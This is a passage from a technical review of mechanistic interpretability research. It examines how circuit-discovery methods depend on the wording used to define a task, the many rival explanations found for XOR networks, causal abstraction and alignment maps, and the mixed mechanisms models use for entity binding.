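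Rewording a sentence, however, can change the circuit found for it. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in different frames. They made the circuits large enough to be reasonably faithful on average. The frames fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. Averaging over all the frames would have combined the two groups' circuits into a single "agreement circuit".

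The position of the noun that decides the verb may explain the split, though Wu and colleagues' results don't establish this. In six of the 15 frames, including "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, so its number is available at the position where the model makes the prediction. In the other nine, such as "The book from the tables", attention heads have to carry the number forward from an earlier word. The task description "Make the verb agree with its subject" doesn't specify where the subject is, but if the subject's position does explain the split, a researcher who had written down the steps beforehand could have predicted it.

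A circuit found on one kind of sentence can make the model prefer the wrong verb form on another. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". The full model had favoured the correct verb form by 12 percentage points, but with this circuit it favoured the wrong one by 22. Running the second sentence's circuit on the first only reduced the preference for the correct form from 35 points to 26. These results come from a single pair of sentences, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

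The researchers found that wording also affected the circuits for the other two tasks and the circuits in Pythia-160M. Franco and colleagues had found a similar effect for the Mary-and-John sentences without using counterfactual prompts, so the effect can't come entirely from the choice of counterfactual. But the evidence is uneven. GPT-2 small's circuits for the Mary-and-John sentences were still not very faithful with 6,000 edges, a fifth of the model's edges. In the year task, where the frames apparently differ only in the decade of the starting year, the circuits changed gradually and formed no clear groups.

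Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing less disruptive than resampling, with an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits. They didn't paraphrase the agreement sentences because they considered them too simple. They compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences. An average over many wordings may stay fairly stable even if the model treats those wordings differently.

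Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This goes further than their results, since about two circuits were enough for agreement across the frames they tested in GPT-2 small. The results better support their more practical warning that someone who edits a circuit to change a model's behaviour can't count on the edit working for wordings that the search didn't include.

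They also found that some circuits with good average scores score very poorly on individual sentences, but this variation is mostly harmless. It often arises because faithfulness divides the circuit's response by the full model's, which can be very small. If switching from the counterfactual to the original raises the full model's metric by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, faithfulness is 5 instead of the ideal 1, although the gap is only 0.04. If the increases are 0.50 and 0.40, faithfulness is 0.8, much closer to the ideal, although the gap is 0.10. Minor edges also make up a greater share of the total when the response is weak. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the responses over all sentences before dividing.

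### Training a sparser model

A model with fewer connections might use one circuit for all wordings. Wu and colleagues tested this on code-writing models that Leo Gao and colleagues had trained with most weights fixed at zero. One of these models has 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. The tasks were to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it and to handle the Python keywords "else" and "elif".

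For quotation marks, circuits from different frames overlapped by 0.31 on average in the sparse model, compared with 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. For the keywords, the figures were both 0.39. So sparse training didn't merge the circuits. (These overlaps are still far from zero. Two random circuits of the same size would overlap by about 0.03.)

Within the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. For the keywords, it rose from 0.36 with 14.8 million nonzero weights to 0.45 with 0.9 million. But overlap between circuits for the two different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the smaller models may have been using the same few parts for everything, without developing one procedure per task.

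Wu and colleagues regard separate circuits for separate wordings as a defect. They argue that people can handle all the sentences with one procedure, so a model that needs several is storing redundant ones and is less intelligent than it could be. This is doubtful for subject-verb agreement if the circuits differ according to the subject's position. Reading the subject's grammatical number from the current word and retrieving it from an earlier word are different operations, and a well-designed program would need both.

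### Circuits that serve every task

Two circuits that overlap don't necessarily carry out the same procedure. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for two tasks, the Mary-and-John sentences and questions about coloured objects, share 78% of their attention heads. They took this as a sign of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that the model might need the shared parts for every task.

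They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG to find the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with components (whole attention heads and feedforward layers) and once with the individual neurons inside the feedforward layers.

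| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity: extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits were consistent across examples but almost completely unspecific to their tasks. For example, removing the circuit for science questions typically hurt addition about as much as removing the addition circuit did. The neuron circuits did much more damage to their own task than to others, but hardly any neurons recurred from one example to the next. A second scoring method showed the same difference in specificity, with gaps of 5.4 points for component circuits and 26.8 for neuron circuits.

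The component result is partly due to how the researchers divided the network. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 feedforward layers, and the top 10% is about 24 components. For every task, EAP-IG filled almost the whole circuit with feedforward layers, so the circuits could not differ much. These layers do so much general work that removing them resembles disabling the 1,560 transistors that every game needed. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were feedforward layers.

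Edges may describe a circuit more specifically than components do. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small shared at least a quarter of their nodes, but often only 5 to 15% of their edges. Similarly, when Franco and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John task in four languages, they found that the model reused components across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

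Using features, the units sparse autoencoders extract, may not solve the problem either. Li and Subramani found that feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. For the Mary-and-John sentences, removing the features shared by most examples left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing the top features of an individual example made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the sentence frame, while the features that pick out the name change from sentence to sentence.

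### Letting the circuit define the task

People's idea of a task doesn't match the circuits, so Wu and colleagues suggest defining tasks by circuits instead. A task would be *the set of samples that engage the same circuit*. By this definition, GPT-2 small has two agreement tasks, or more if further frames engage other circuits.

Using circuits to decide which sentences belong to a task looks circular, because researchers usually need the task to choose which sentences to average over, and they need that average to find the circuit. CEAP avoids this problem because it can find a circuit for a single sentence. Researchers can trace each sentence separately and group the results, much as Franco and colleagues did. They can also group the sentences before searching for circuits. But even for one sentence, CEAP needs a metric and a counterfactual prompt. Wu and colleagues found their two groups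 among sentences they had already collected, paired and scored as examples of agreement.

Researchers also have to define "the same circuit". Suppose three sentences have circuits of 10 edges each. The first and second circuits share 7 of their 13 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.54, and so do the second and third. The first and third share only 4 of 16, an overlap of 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first and second count as the same circuit, as do the second and third, but the first and third don't. The gradual changes in the year task could easily produce chains like this, and somebody would have to decide where to divide them.

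Li and Subramani's results add to the difficulty. EAP-IG's component circuits for different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average, so by that measure addition and science questions are close to being one task. At the level of neurons, even two additions might hardly count as the same task. For the same task, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and the second scoring method overlapped by only 0.23, less than EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks. Defining a task by its circuit therefore makes the definition depend on the method and the level of detail.

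Defining a task as whatever engages circuit C also risks making success automatic, because C then performs the task by definition. For this claim to be informative, the grouping has to predict something that researchers didn't use to make it.

Researchers can get this through repeated revision. They might begin with agreement as grammarians describe it, trace single sentences, find the two groups and guess that they differ in whether the subject is the last word. If the guess is right, "Yesterday the book" will engage one circuit and "The book, unfortunately," the other, and damaging the heads that carry number forward will cause errors in the second example and few in the first. If these predictions fail, the researchers should give up the grouping or look for another difference. Geneticists came to ask how genes make enzymes instead of how they make traits in roughly this way, starting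 from a description that could guide their work without having to be right.

Wu and colleagues have only begun such a cycle, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to tell which wordings will engage the same circuit. Revision also starts from whatever the researchers sampled. However finely they divide agreement sentences, they won't learn whether one of the circuits also helps to choose between "this" and "these" until somebody thinks to include those words.

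## Exclusive-or: one exact task, many circuits and algorithms

Researchers can describe the exclusive-or (XOR) task completely, whereas they can never collect every English sentence that tests agreement. XOR takes two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. So (0,1) and (1,0) give 1, while (0,0) and (1,1) give 0, and these four cases cover every possible input. If a task description alone could determine what to trace, this one should.

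In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this with networks small enough for a program to try every circuit. They counted the explanations of each network that passed the field's usual tests. Their main example is a network that computes XOR perfectly, with two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron.

Researchers can look for an explanation in two ways. In "where-then-what", they find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute. In "what-then-where", they write down an algorithm and then search the network for neurons that carry out its steps.

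### Finding the circuit first

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept those that always gave the right answer. In the main example, 85 circuits passed. This count is generous because circuits don't have to be minimal, and two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection.

The next step is to say what each neuron in a circuit computes. The researchers looked only for logic gates, such as AND and OR, so they had to choose a cut-off that turns each neuron's activation into a 0 or a 1. Often more than one cut-off works. In a second XOR network of the same size, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. With a cut-off of 0.321 it is on only for (0,0), so it computes "neither input is 1". With a cut-off of −0.003 it is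 off only for (1,1), so it computes "not both inputs are 1".

These choices multiply along the circuit. The researchers list 24 readings of one circuit in this second network. Here are two of them, rewritten in terms of the original inputs:

| Neuron | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, neuron 1 | Not both inputs are 1 | Not both inputs are 1 |
| First layer, neuron 2 | Neither input is 1 | Neither input is 1 |
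| Second layer, neuron 1 | The inputs are equal | Both inputs are 1 |
| Second layer, neuron 2 | Not both inputs are 1 | Exactly one input is 1 |
| Output | The opposite of second layer, neuron 1 | A copy of second layer, neuron 2 |

Both readings give the right answers and fit the activations on all four inputs, but they differ about which neuron the output depends on. Changing the two neurons one at a time might show that one or both readings are wrong. However, a reading can pass without this test, because it only has to fit the activations in normal runs.

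In the main example, the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total. Much of this variety comes from requiring neurons to be described as logic gates. The neuron with two possible cut-offs has three levels of activity, so "activity falls as the number of 1s rises" describes it better than either gate does.

### Starting from an algorithm

The second strategy does include interventions. It relies on causal abstraction, the method Budding and Zednik discussed. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal theory of this method. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a group of neurons, with a rule for translating their activations into the variable's values. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

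Take the algorithm "(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)", meaning at least one but not both. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain neuron carries the value of "a AND b". To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1,1), saves the neuron's activation and inserts it into a run on (1,0). The algorithm predicts what should happen:

| Run | a OR b | a AND b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run on (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
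| Normal run on (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run on (1,0) with "a AND b" taken from (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The swap changes the algorithm's output from 1 to 0, so the network's output should change in the same way. If it doesn't, the neuron doesn't play its proposed role in the algorithm.

Any of the four inputs can receive a value from any of the four, so there are 16 swaps for each variable. The score is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

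IIA = swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps

Swaps that should change nothing also help tell algorithms apart. A rival algorithm, "(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)", can be tested with a swap from (0,1) into (1,0). If the neuron carries "a AND b", its value is 0 for both inputs and the output stays 1. If it carries "a AND NOT b", its value drops from 1 to 0 and so does the output, so no neuron can pass both tests.

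Both algorithms can still pass the test in different places within the same network. Méloux and colleagues tested these two in their main example, and both scored perfectly, with 159 successful matches between variables and neurons.

In the second network, they tried all 56 XOR formulas that they could build from AND, OR and NOT up to a fixed depth. Only 4 matched, and all of them combine "a AND b" with "a OR b", or the negations of these. Two are the same formula rewritten by a rule of logic, and they use the same neurons. The other two add a redundant check. The test therefore left what is arguably a single algorithm, but it didn't settle which neuron carries "a OR b", because either of two neurons in the first layer could.

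As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful match, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

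By contrast, when the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, then levelled off. They had expected something like this, because a network with more to do has fewer neurons to spare for each task. The result suggests that researchers might narrow down the explanation of one behaviour by looking at what else the network does.

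### Matching rules that fit anything

So far each variable has belonged to particular neurons, but larger networks often spread a variable over many of them. Researchers handle this with an alignment map, a reversible function that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates. For example, if a variable depends on the sum of two neurons' activations, a map can turn that sum into a single coordinate. The researcher swaps the value of this coordinate and then converts the coordinates back to neuron activations. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation.

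The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if nonlinear maps are allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and, for each possible output, has a state that leads to it. The network also needs enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

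A flexible map can act roughly like a lookup table. Suppose a network performs XOR without ever computing "a AND b". The map can identify which input produced the layer's activity, compute "a AND b" itself and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map produces a state that makes the later layers give the predicted answer. The network then passes every test, even though only the map computes "a AND b".

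The researchers found such maps in practice when they tested a simple algorithm for the Mary-and-John task. The algorithm checks whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. Flexible maps reached 100% IIA on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. These maps also matched the algorithm, though less well, to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only late in the training of a 410-million-parameter model, roughly when it learned the task.

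This pattern seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can sometimes link unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

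Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. Exclusive-or doesn't allow this check, because its four inputs are the whole task, apart from noise. The drawback of a complete description is that it leaves no unseen cases on which a bad explanation could fail.

Philosophers have long worried that if an object's states can be matched to a program's states freely enough, almost any object could count as running almost any program. Many assumed that adding causal requirements would solve the problem. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the proof by Sutter and colleagues amounts to an even stronger version of this worry. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the narrower point that agreement between a network and an algorithm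 under every matching intervention does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

The swap test is still informative if researchers limit which kinds of maps they allow. But those limits have to come from a theory of how networks store information, because the truth table for XOR doesn't include such a theory.

### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small

A network with a handful of neurons might be a special case, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in language models, mainly GPT-2 small. These circuits, which they call sheaves, must be able to do a task with every other edge set to zero. This requirement is stricter than the usual patching, where the rest of the model still supplies values from a similar prompt. After finding one sheaf, their program searches again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

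For the Mary-and-John task, it found two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each ranks the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, mostly of grammar, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5 to 11%, and each sheaf was at least 91% accurate.

Another measurement casts doubt on whether GPT-2 small contains two separate mechanisms. When the researchers removed the first sheaf's edges from the full model, it chose the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remained. The second sheaf therefore doesn't simply take over as a backup, either because it depends heavily on the 96 edges it shares with the first or because the thousands of edges outside both sheaves interfere with it.

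Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf, only 11 appeared in every sheaf, and they take this as evidence against a common core. But those 11 edges alone do the task with over 90% accuracy, and just three of them reach 86.7%. These three form a path from the input through the first feedforward layer and head 10.7 to the output.

Wang and colleagues had classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that makes the names it attends to less likely, which suggests how such a short path could work. The sheaf leaves out the inputs that direct the head's attention, so the head probably attends to all the words about equally. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would then reduce the likelihood of "John" more. If this is right, the three edges solve the task by counting names, which is very different from the procedure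 Wang and colleagues found in the full model. High accuracy in isolation shows that a set of edges can do a task, but not that the model normally does it that way.

Whether these three edges are essential depends on how researchers define the task. Removing all three from the sheaves Chen and colleagues had already found lowered accuracy to 52.3% on average. When they prohibited the three edges from the start, their program found no sheaf for the whole task that scored above 80%. But when they split the sentences by name order and searched each half separately, the program found small, working circuits without any of the three.

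The choice of output also matters, because fewer circuits succeed when they must explain more of it. The researchers compared two goals using edge pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. When circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, the least similar pair overlapped by 0.064. When they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all words, the lowest overlap was 0.340.

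Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. To a first approximation, each edge adds a small amount to the score, and the answer is right if the total is high enough. Suppose six edges contribute 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and the total must reach 6. The pairs 5 + 1, 4 + 2 and 3 + 3 all reach it, and they share no edges. With 32,000 edges there are far more combinations, so some are bound to give nearly the same result.

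This example also supports a more modest conclusion than the one Chen and colleagues draw. All six edges contribute at once in the intact model, so the three pairs are sufficient parts of one broad computation, and calling them competing mechanisms seems misleading. It is unclear how often circuits are interchangeable in this way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways write the answer at the same time, but the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer but less common when it was confident.

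### Is there one right explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers have to extract. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. On this view, most of the 45,543 readings are wrong, and the tests were too weak to reject them.

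Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they weren't roughly true. They argue that networks' accurate predictions about new data would be equally surprising if their internal structure didn't correspond to anything in the world. This is a good reason to expect some structure, but a weaker reason to expect a unique explanation, which they also infer. An XOR network isn't an ideal test of their view, however, because it is trained on every case and barely has to generalise.

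Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard would help with the neuron that has three levels of activity, since neither gate matches it closely. But the closest match is a complete record of the network's arithmetic, which they admit is always available and seldom illuminating. They accept that someone has to decide how much detail to leave out, and say that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it.

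If they are right about extraction, a task description is a starting point for studying the network, and researchers should expect to correct it. They still need some description of the task, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a chosen set of inputs.

Williams and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject "One True Decomposition". Biologists study the same animal as a system of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only correct description. Similarly, sparse autoencoders produce more or fewer features depending on their settings. Researchers often treat this as a failure to find the correct set, which assumes that one exists. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. A task description would then have to state what the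 explanation is for, since someone who wants to detect deception may need a different decomposition from someone who wants to control the output.

This fits explanations at different levels better than it fits the XOR results. Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the purpose and level of detail fixed. Both readings in the table describe gates in the same five neurons, but they conflict about what the output depends on. Williams and colleagues needn't accept both, because their standard includes successful intervention, and an experiment on the two neurons could give evidence against either.

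Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness matters. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets researchers predict and control a network, they may not need it to be the only one. Having several explanations is more of a problem if they have to hold in untested situations, where two equally good explanations may disagree.

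Others would add criteria to narrow the candidates. Simplicity is one such criterion, but it didn't single out one explanation in the XOR networks, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron justifies dismissing an entirely different candidate. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes stability, because replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can change the circuit considerably. Researchers who take this approach can still begin with a task description, but they should also state the extra criteria, since the task doesn't determine them.

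Researchers can also compare models' algorithms without writing any down. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) reason that if two models share an algorithm, altering the parts that don't matter should make their internal activity indistinguishable. They make several such variants of each model and check whether a variant resembles its own original more than it resembles the other model. They first tested this on 600 small transformers, built to use six known procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The method distinguished the procedures and rated the four that sort the list as more similar to one another than to the two that count.

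On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 when compared with each other, against averages of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. So researchers can learn that two models probably solve a task differently before they can say how either one does it. The method still needs a task to supply the sentences and a circuit to show which parts are safe to alter. Sun and Toneva took their circuits from earlier studies. If several circuits would have passed, the result could depend on which one those studies found.

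## Entity binding: one named task, several mechanisms

In the XOR networks, one task had far too many explanations. A task description can also fail in the opposite way, when one name covers inputs that a model handles differently. Entity binding is a good task for studying this. Given the list "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" followed by "Box D contains the", a competent model predicts "key". It has to connect each object with its box, and later find the right object from the letter alone.

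### A single circuit for finding the right box

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced a circuit for this task in Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. Their prompts listed seven boxes. The list named each object before its box and the question named the box first, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating a phrase it had already seen. Using path patching, they worked back from the output and found 72 attention heads in four groups:

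1. Structure readers, at the "D" in the list, collect information about that part of the sentence.
2. Position detectors, at the "D" in the question, pick up where in the list the matching box stood.
3. Position transmitters carry this information to the last word.
4. Value fetchers use it to attend to the object in that place, and copy "key" to the output.

To find out what the position heads carry, the researchers patched in their outputs from a second prompt with different objects and letters. For example, if the original prompt asked about the first of three boxes and the second prompt asked about the third, the patched model tended to name the third object in the original prompt's list. Neither the object nor the letter from the second prompt appeared in the original, so the heads must have carried a position in the list.

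Prakash and colleagues concluded that the model mainly tracks position. Their circuit and the full model each answered 66% of prompts correctly, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. This gave the circuit a faithfulness of 1.00. Faithfulness here is the ratio of the two accuracies, so the circuit and the model may have gotten different prompts right.

### Three ways to find an answer

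In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) doubted that position alone explains entity binding. The best evidence for the positional account came from lists of two or three pairs, and in lists of seven, position predicted models' answers poorly. This is compatible with a perfect faithfulness score, because a set of heads can reproduce a behaviour even if researchers don't fully understand what the heads do.

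The researchers wrote down three procedures that could retrieve an answer and built pairs of prompts for which each procedure predicts a different word. One original prompt lists what four people love, pairing Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and then asks what Tim loves. Its counterfactual pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They patched the residual stream at the last word of the counterfactual into the original, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. Without patching, the answer is "tea".

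| Mechanism | Information patched in | Predicted answer in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism seems to require the answer in order to find it, because attention only reaches earlier tokens. In "The key is in box D", the model processes "key" before "D", so the information stored at "key" can't include the letter. A head that searches the objects for one marked "D" will find nothing. An earlier step has to identify which object belongs to "D" and pass on a pointer to it.

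A pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from the answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by changing the counterfactual so that Ann loves cod, a word missing from the original prompt. If the patched values had contained the finished answer, the model would have output "cod". It didn't output "cod" when they patched this layer, but it did when they patched the next one, after retrieval.

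They then used lists of 20 pairs. The positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last pairs, but explained only about 20% of the answers for pairs in the middle. Many of the other answers came from pairs close to the patched position, which suggests that the positional signal was imprecise there. The lexical and reflexive signals were precise. The model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last item in its group and on the reflexive mechanism when it was the first.

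The researchers combined all three in a formula for the score of each pair i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex [if i = l] + w_ref [if i = r]

Here p, l and r are the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out, and N is a bell curve centred on p that is wider for positions in the middle of the list. The weights w are fitted to the model's behaviour, and the lexical and reflexive weights also depend on position in the list.

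The formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A purely positional account scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every pair as equally likely. This comparison exaggerates the need for three mechanisms, because the positional account put all its probability on one pair. A blurred positional signal alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group was the answer, but adding the other two mechanisms raised the score to at least 0.94 in every case. The researchers found the same overall pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, although they tested only two on all ten versions of the task.

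"Find the object that belongs to this box" correctly describes the task, but it doesn't specify a single procedure. The three mechanisms act together on the same prompt, in proportions that vary with position in the list, so sorting prompts into groups can't fully separate them.

### How averaging hides a mixture

Some datasets might contain a cleaner division, with some prompts using one route through the network and others using another. Suppose half the prompts rely on edge A and half on edge B, while edge C makes a small contribution to all of them:

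| Edge | Score on the first half | Score on the second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.3, the circuit includes both A and B. It then contains the edge that each prompt relies on, so it is faithful to all of them. Neither the list of edges nor the faithfulness score shows that no prompt uses both. A researcher interpreting the circuit may look for a procedure that combines A and B, although none exists.

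A rarely used route can disappear from the circuit. If only one prompt in 20 relies on B, B's average score is 0.05, and it ranks below C. A circuit that leaves out B fails on those prompts but works on the other 95%, so its average faithfulness may still look excellent.

Rai and colleagues created such a mixture on purpose. They combined 300 additions such as "10 + 50 =" with 300 entity-binding prompts and used EAP-IG to find one circuit for all 600 in Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the top 5% of edges, about 50,000 of roughly a million. For comparison, they also found a circuit for each task alone:

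| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task. (A score below zero means the circuit does worse than the empty circuit.) The mixed circuit works on both tasks, and it does better on binding than the circuit found for binding alone. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits, but someone who saw only its faithfulness scores would have no reason to suspect this.

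The effect doesn't occur every time. When the researchers used EAP, a cruder method, on the same two tasks, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on binding, so it was more or less a circuit for addition alone. EAP did reproduce the effect in seven of the nine mixtures they tried. Exact patching, which they had enough compute to run only on GPT-2 small, also gave a circuit that worked on both tasks in its mixture.

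### Testing circuits on variants of the same task

Addition is easy to tell apart from a question about boxes. To see whether ordinary datasets contain similar mixtures, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For entity binding, they changed the number of boxes, the position of the box being asked about, or the punctuation, or they replaced letter labels with colours. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on prompts from other variants that differed in one such way.

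They judged transfer as in the Mary-and-John comparison, against the new variant's own circuit. The allowed shortfall depended on how much the scores varied when the researchers resampled the test prompts, and was typically about six percentage points. They counted each pair of variants separately in each of the three models:

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
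| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Mary-and-John sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

The position of the box made a large difference in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models. On questions about the eighth of eight boxes, the circuit found for those questions had a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit found for first-box questions scored only 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own questions, but the full results give 0.80.) The eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, with no shortfall, so this pair counts as a one-way transfer.

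Failure in both directions is better evidence of separate mechanisms, but some of those cases are weak. In Qwen2.5-7B, the eighth-box circuit counts as failing on the fourth box because it scores 0.92 there, while the fourth box's own circuit scores 0.98. It also counts as failing on the third box, with 0.96 against 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to the ideal score of 1. The remaining binding case, between the first and eighth boxes in Llama-3.1-8B, is more convincing, with scores of 0.52 against 0.91 in one direction and 0.79 against 0.97 in the other. Replacing the names in the Mary-and-John sentences with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y" also gave more convincing evidence, with failure in both directions in all three models.

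The allowed shortfall also leaves out noise from the choice of prompts used to find the circuits. Rai and colleagues resampled only the test prompts, but a new sample of the prompts used to find a circuit can produce a different one. Circuits found from separate halves of a single variant's data had an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was hardly lower, at 0.55, for pairs of variants with one-way transfer, and it was 0.45 for the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions.

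The results don't fully fit the three mechanisms either. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the first and last boxes are the least alike, with an overlap of 0.41, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions. We might expect them to be similar, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position dominates at both ends of a list. Perhaps the model uses the same positional mechanism for both boxes but needs different edges to represent "first" and "last".

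### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the dataset before averaging, an approach they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. Mark these edges 1 and all others 0.
3. Compress each of these long lists into 20 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard technique that preserves as much of the variation between prompts as possible.
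4. Use a clustering program to group prompts with similar numbers.
5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

With four edges, for example, three prompts might have the lists (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The first two prompts share two edges and would probably form one group. The third would form its own group and get its own circuit. The program isn't given the name of any task or variant.

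The researchers compared the method's groups with random groups of the same sizes. The method clearly did better on datasets that mixed several tasks, where every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, for example, the program divided the Mary-and-John sentences and the repeated sequences into seven groups. Each group's circuit worked well on one task and poorly on the other, whereas circuits from random groups worked on both, like the earlier mixed circuit.

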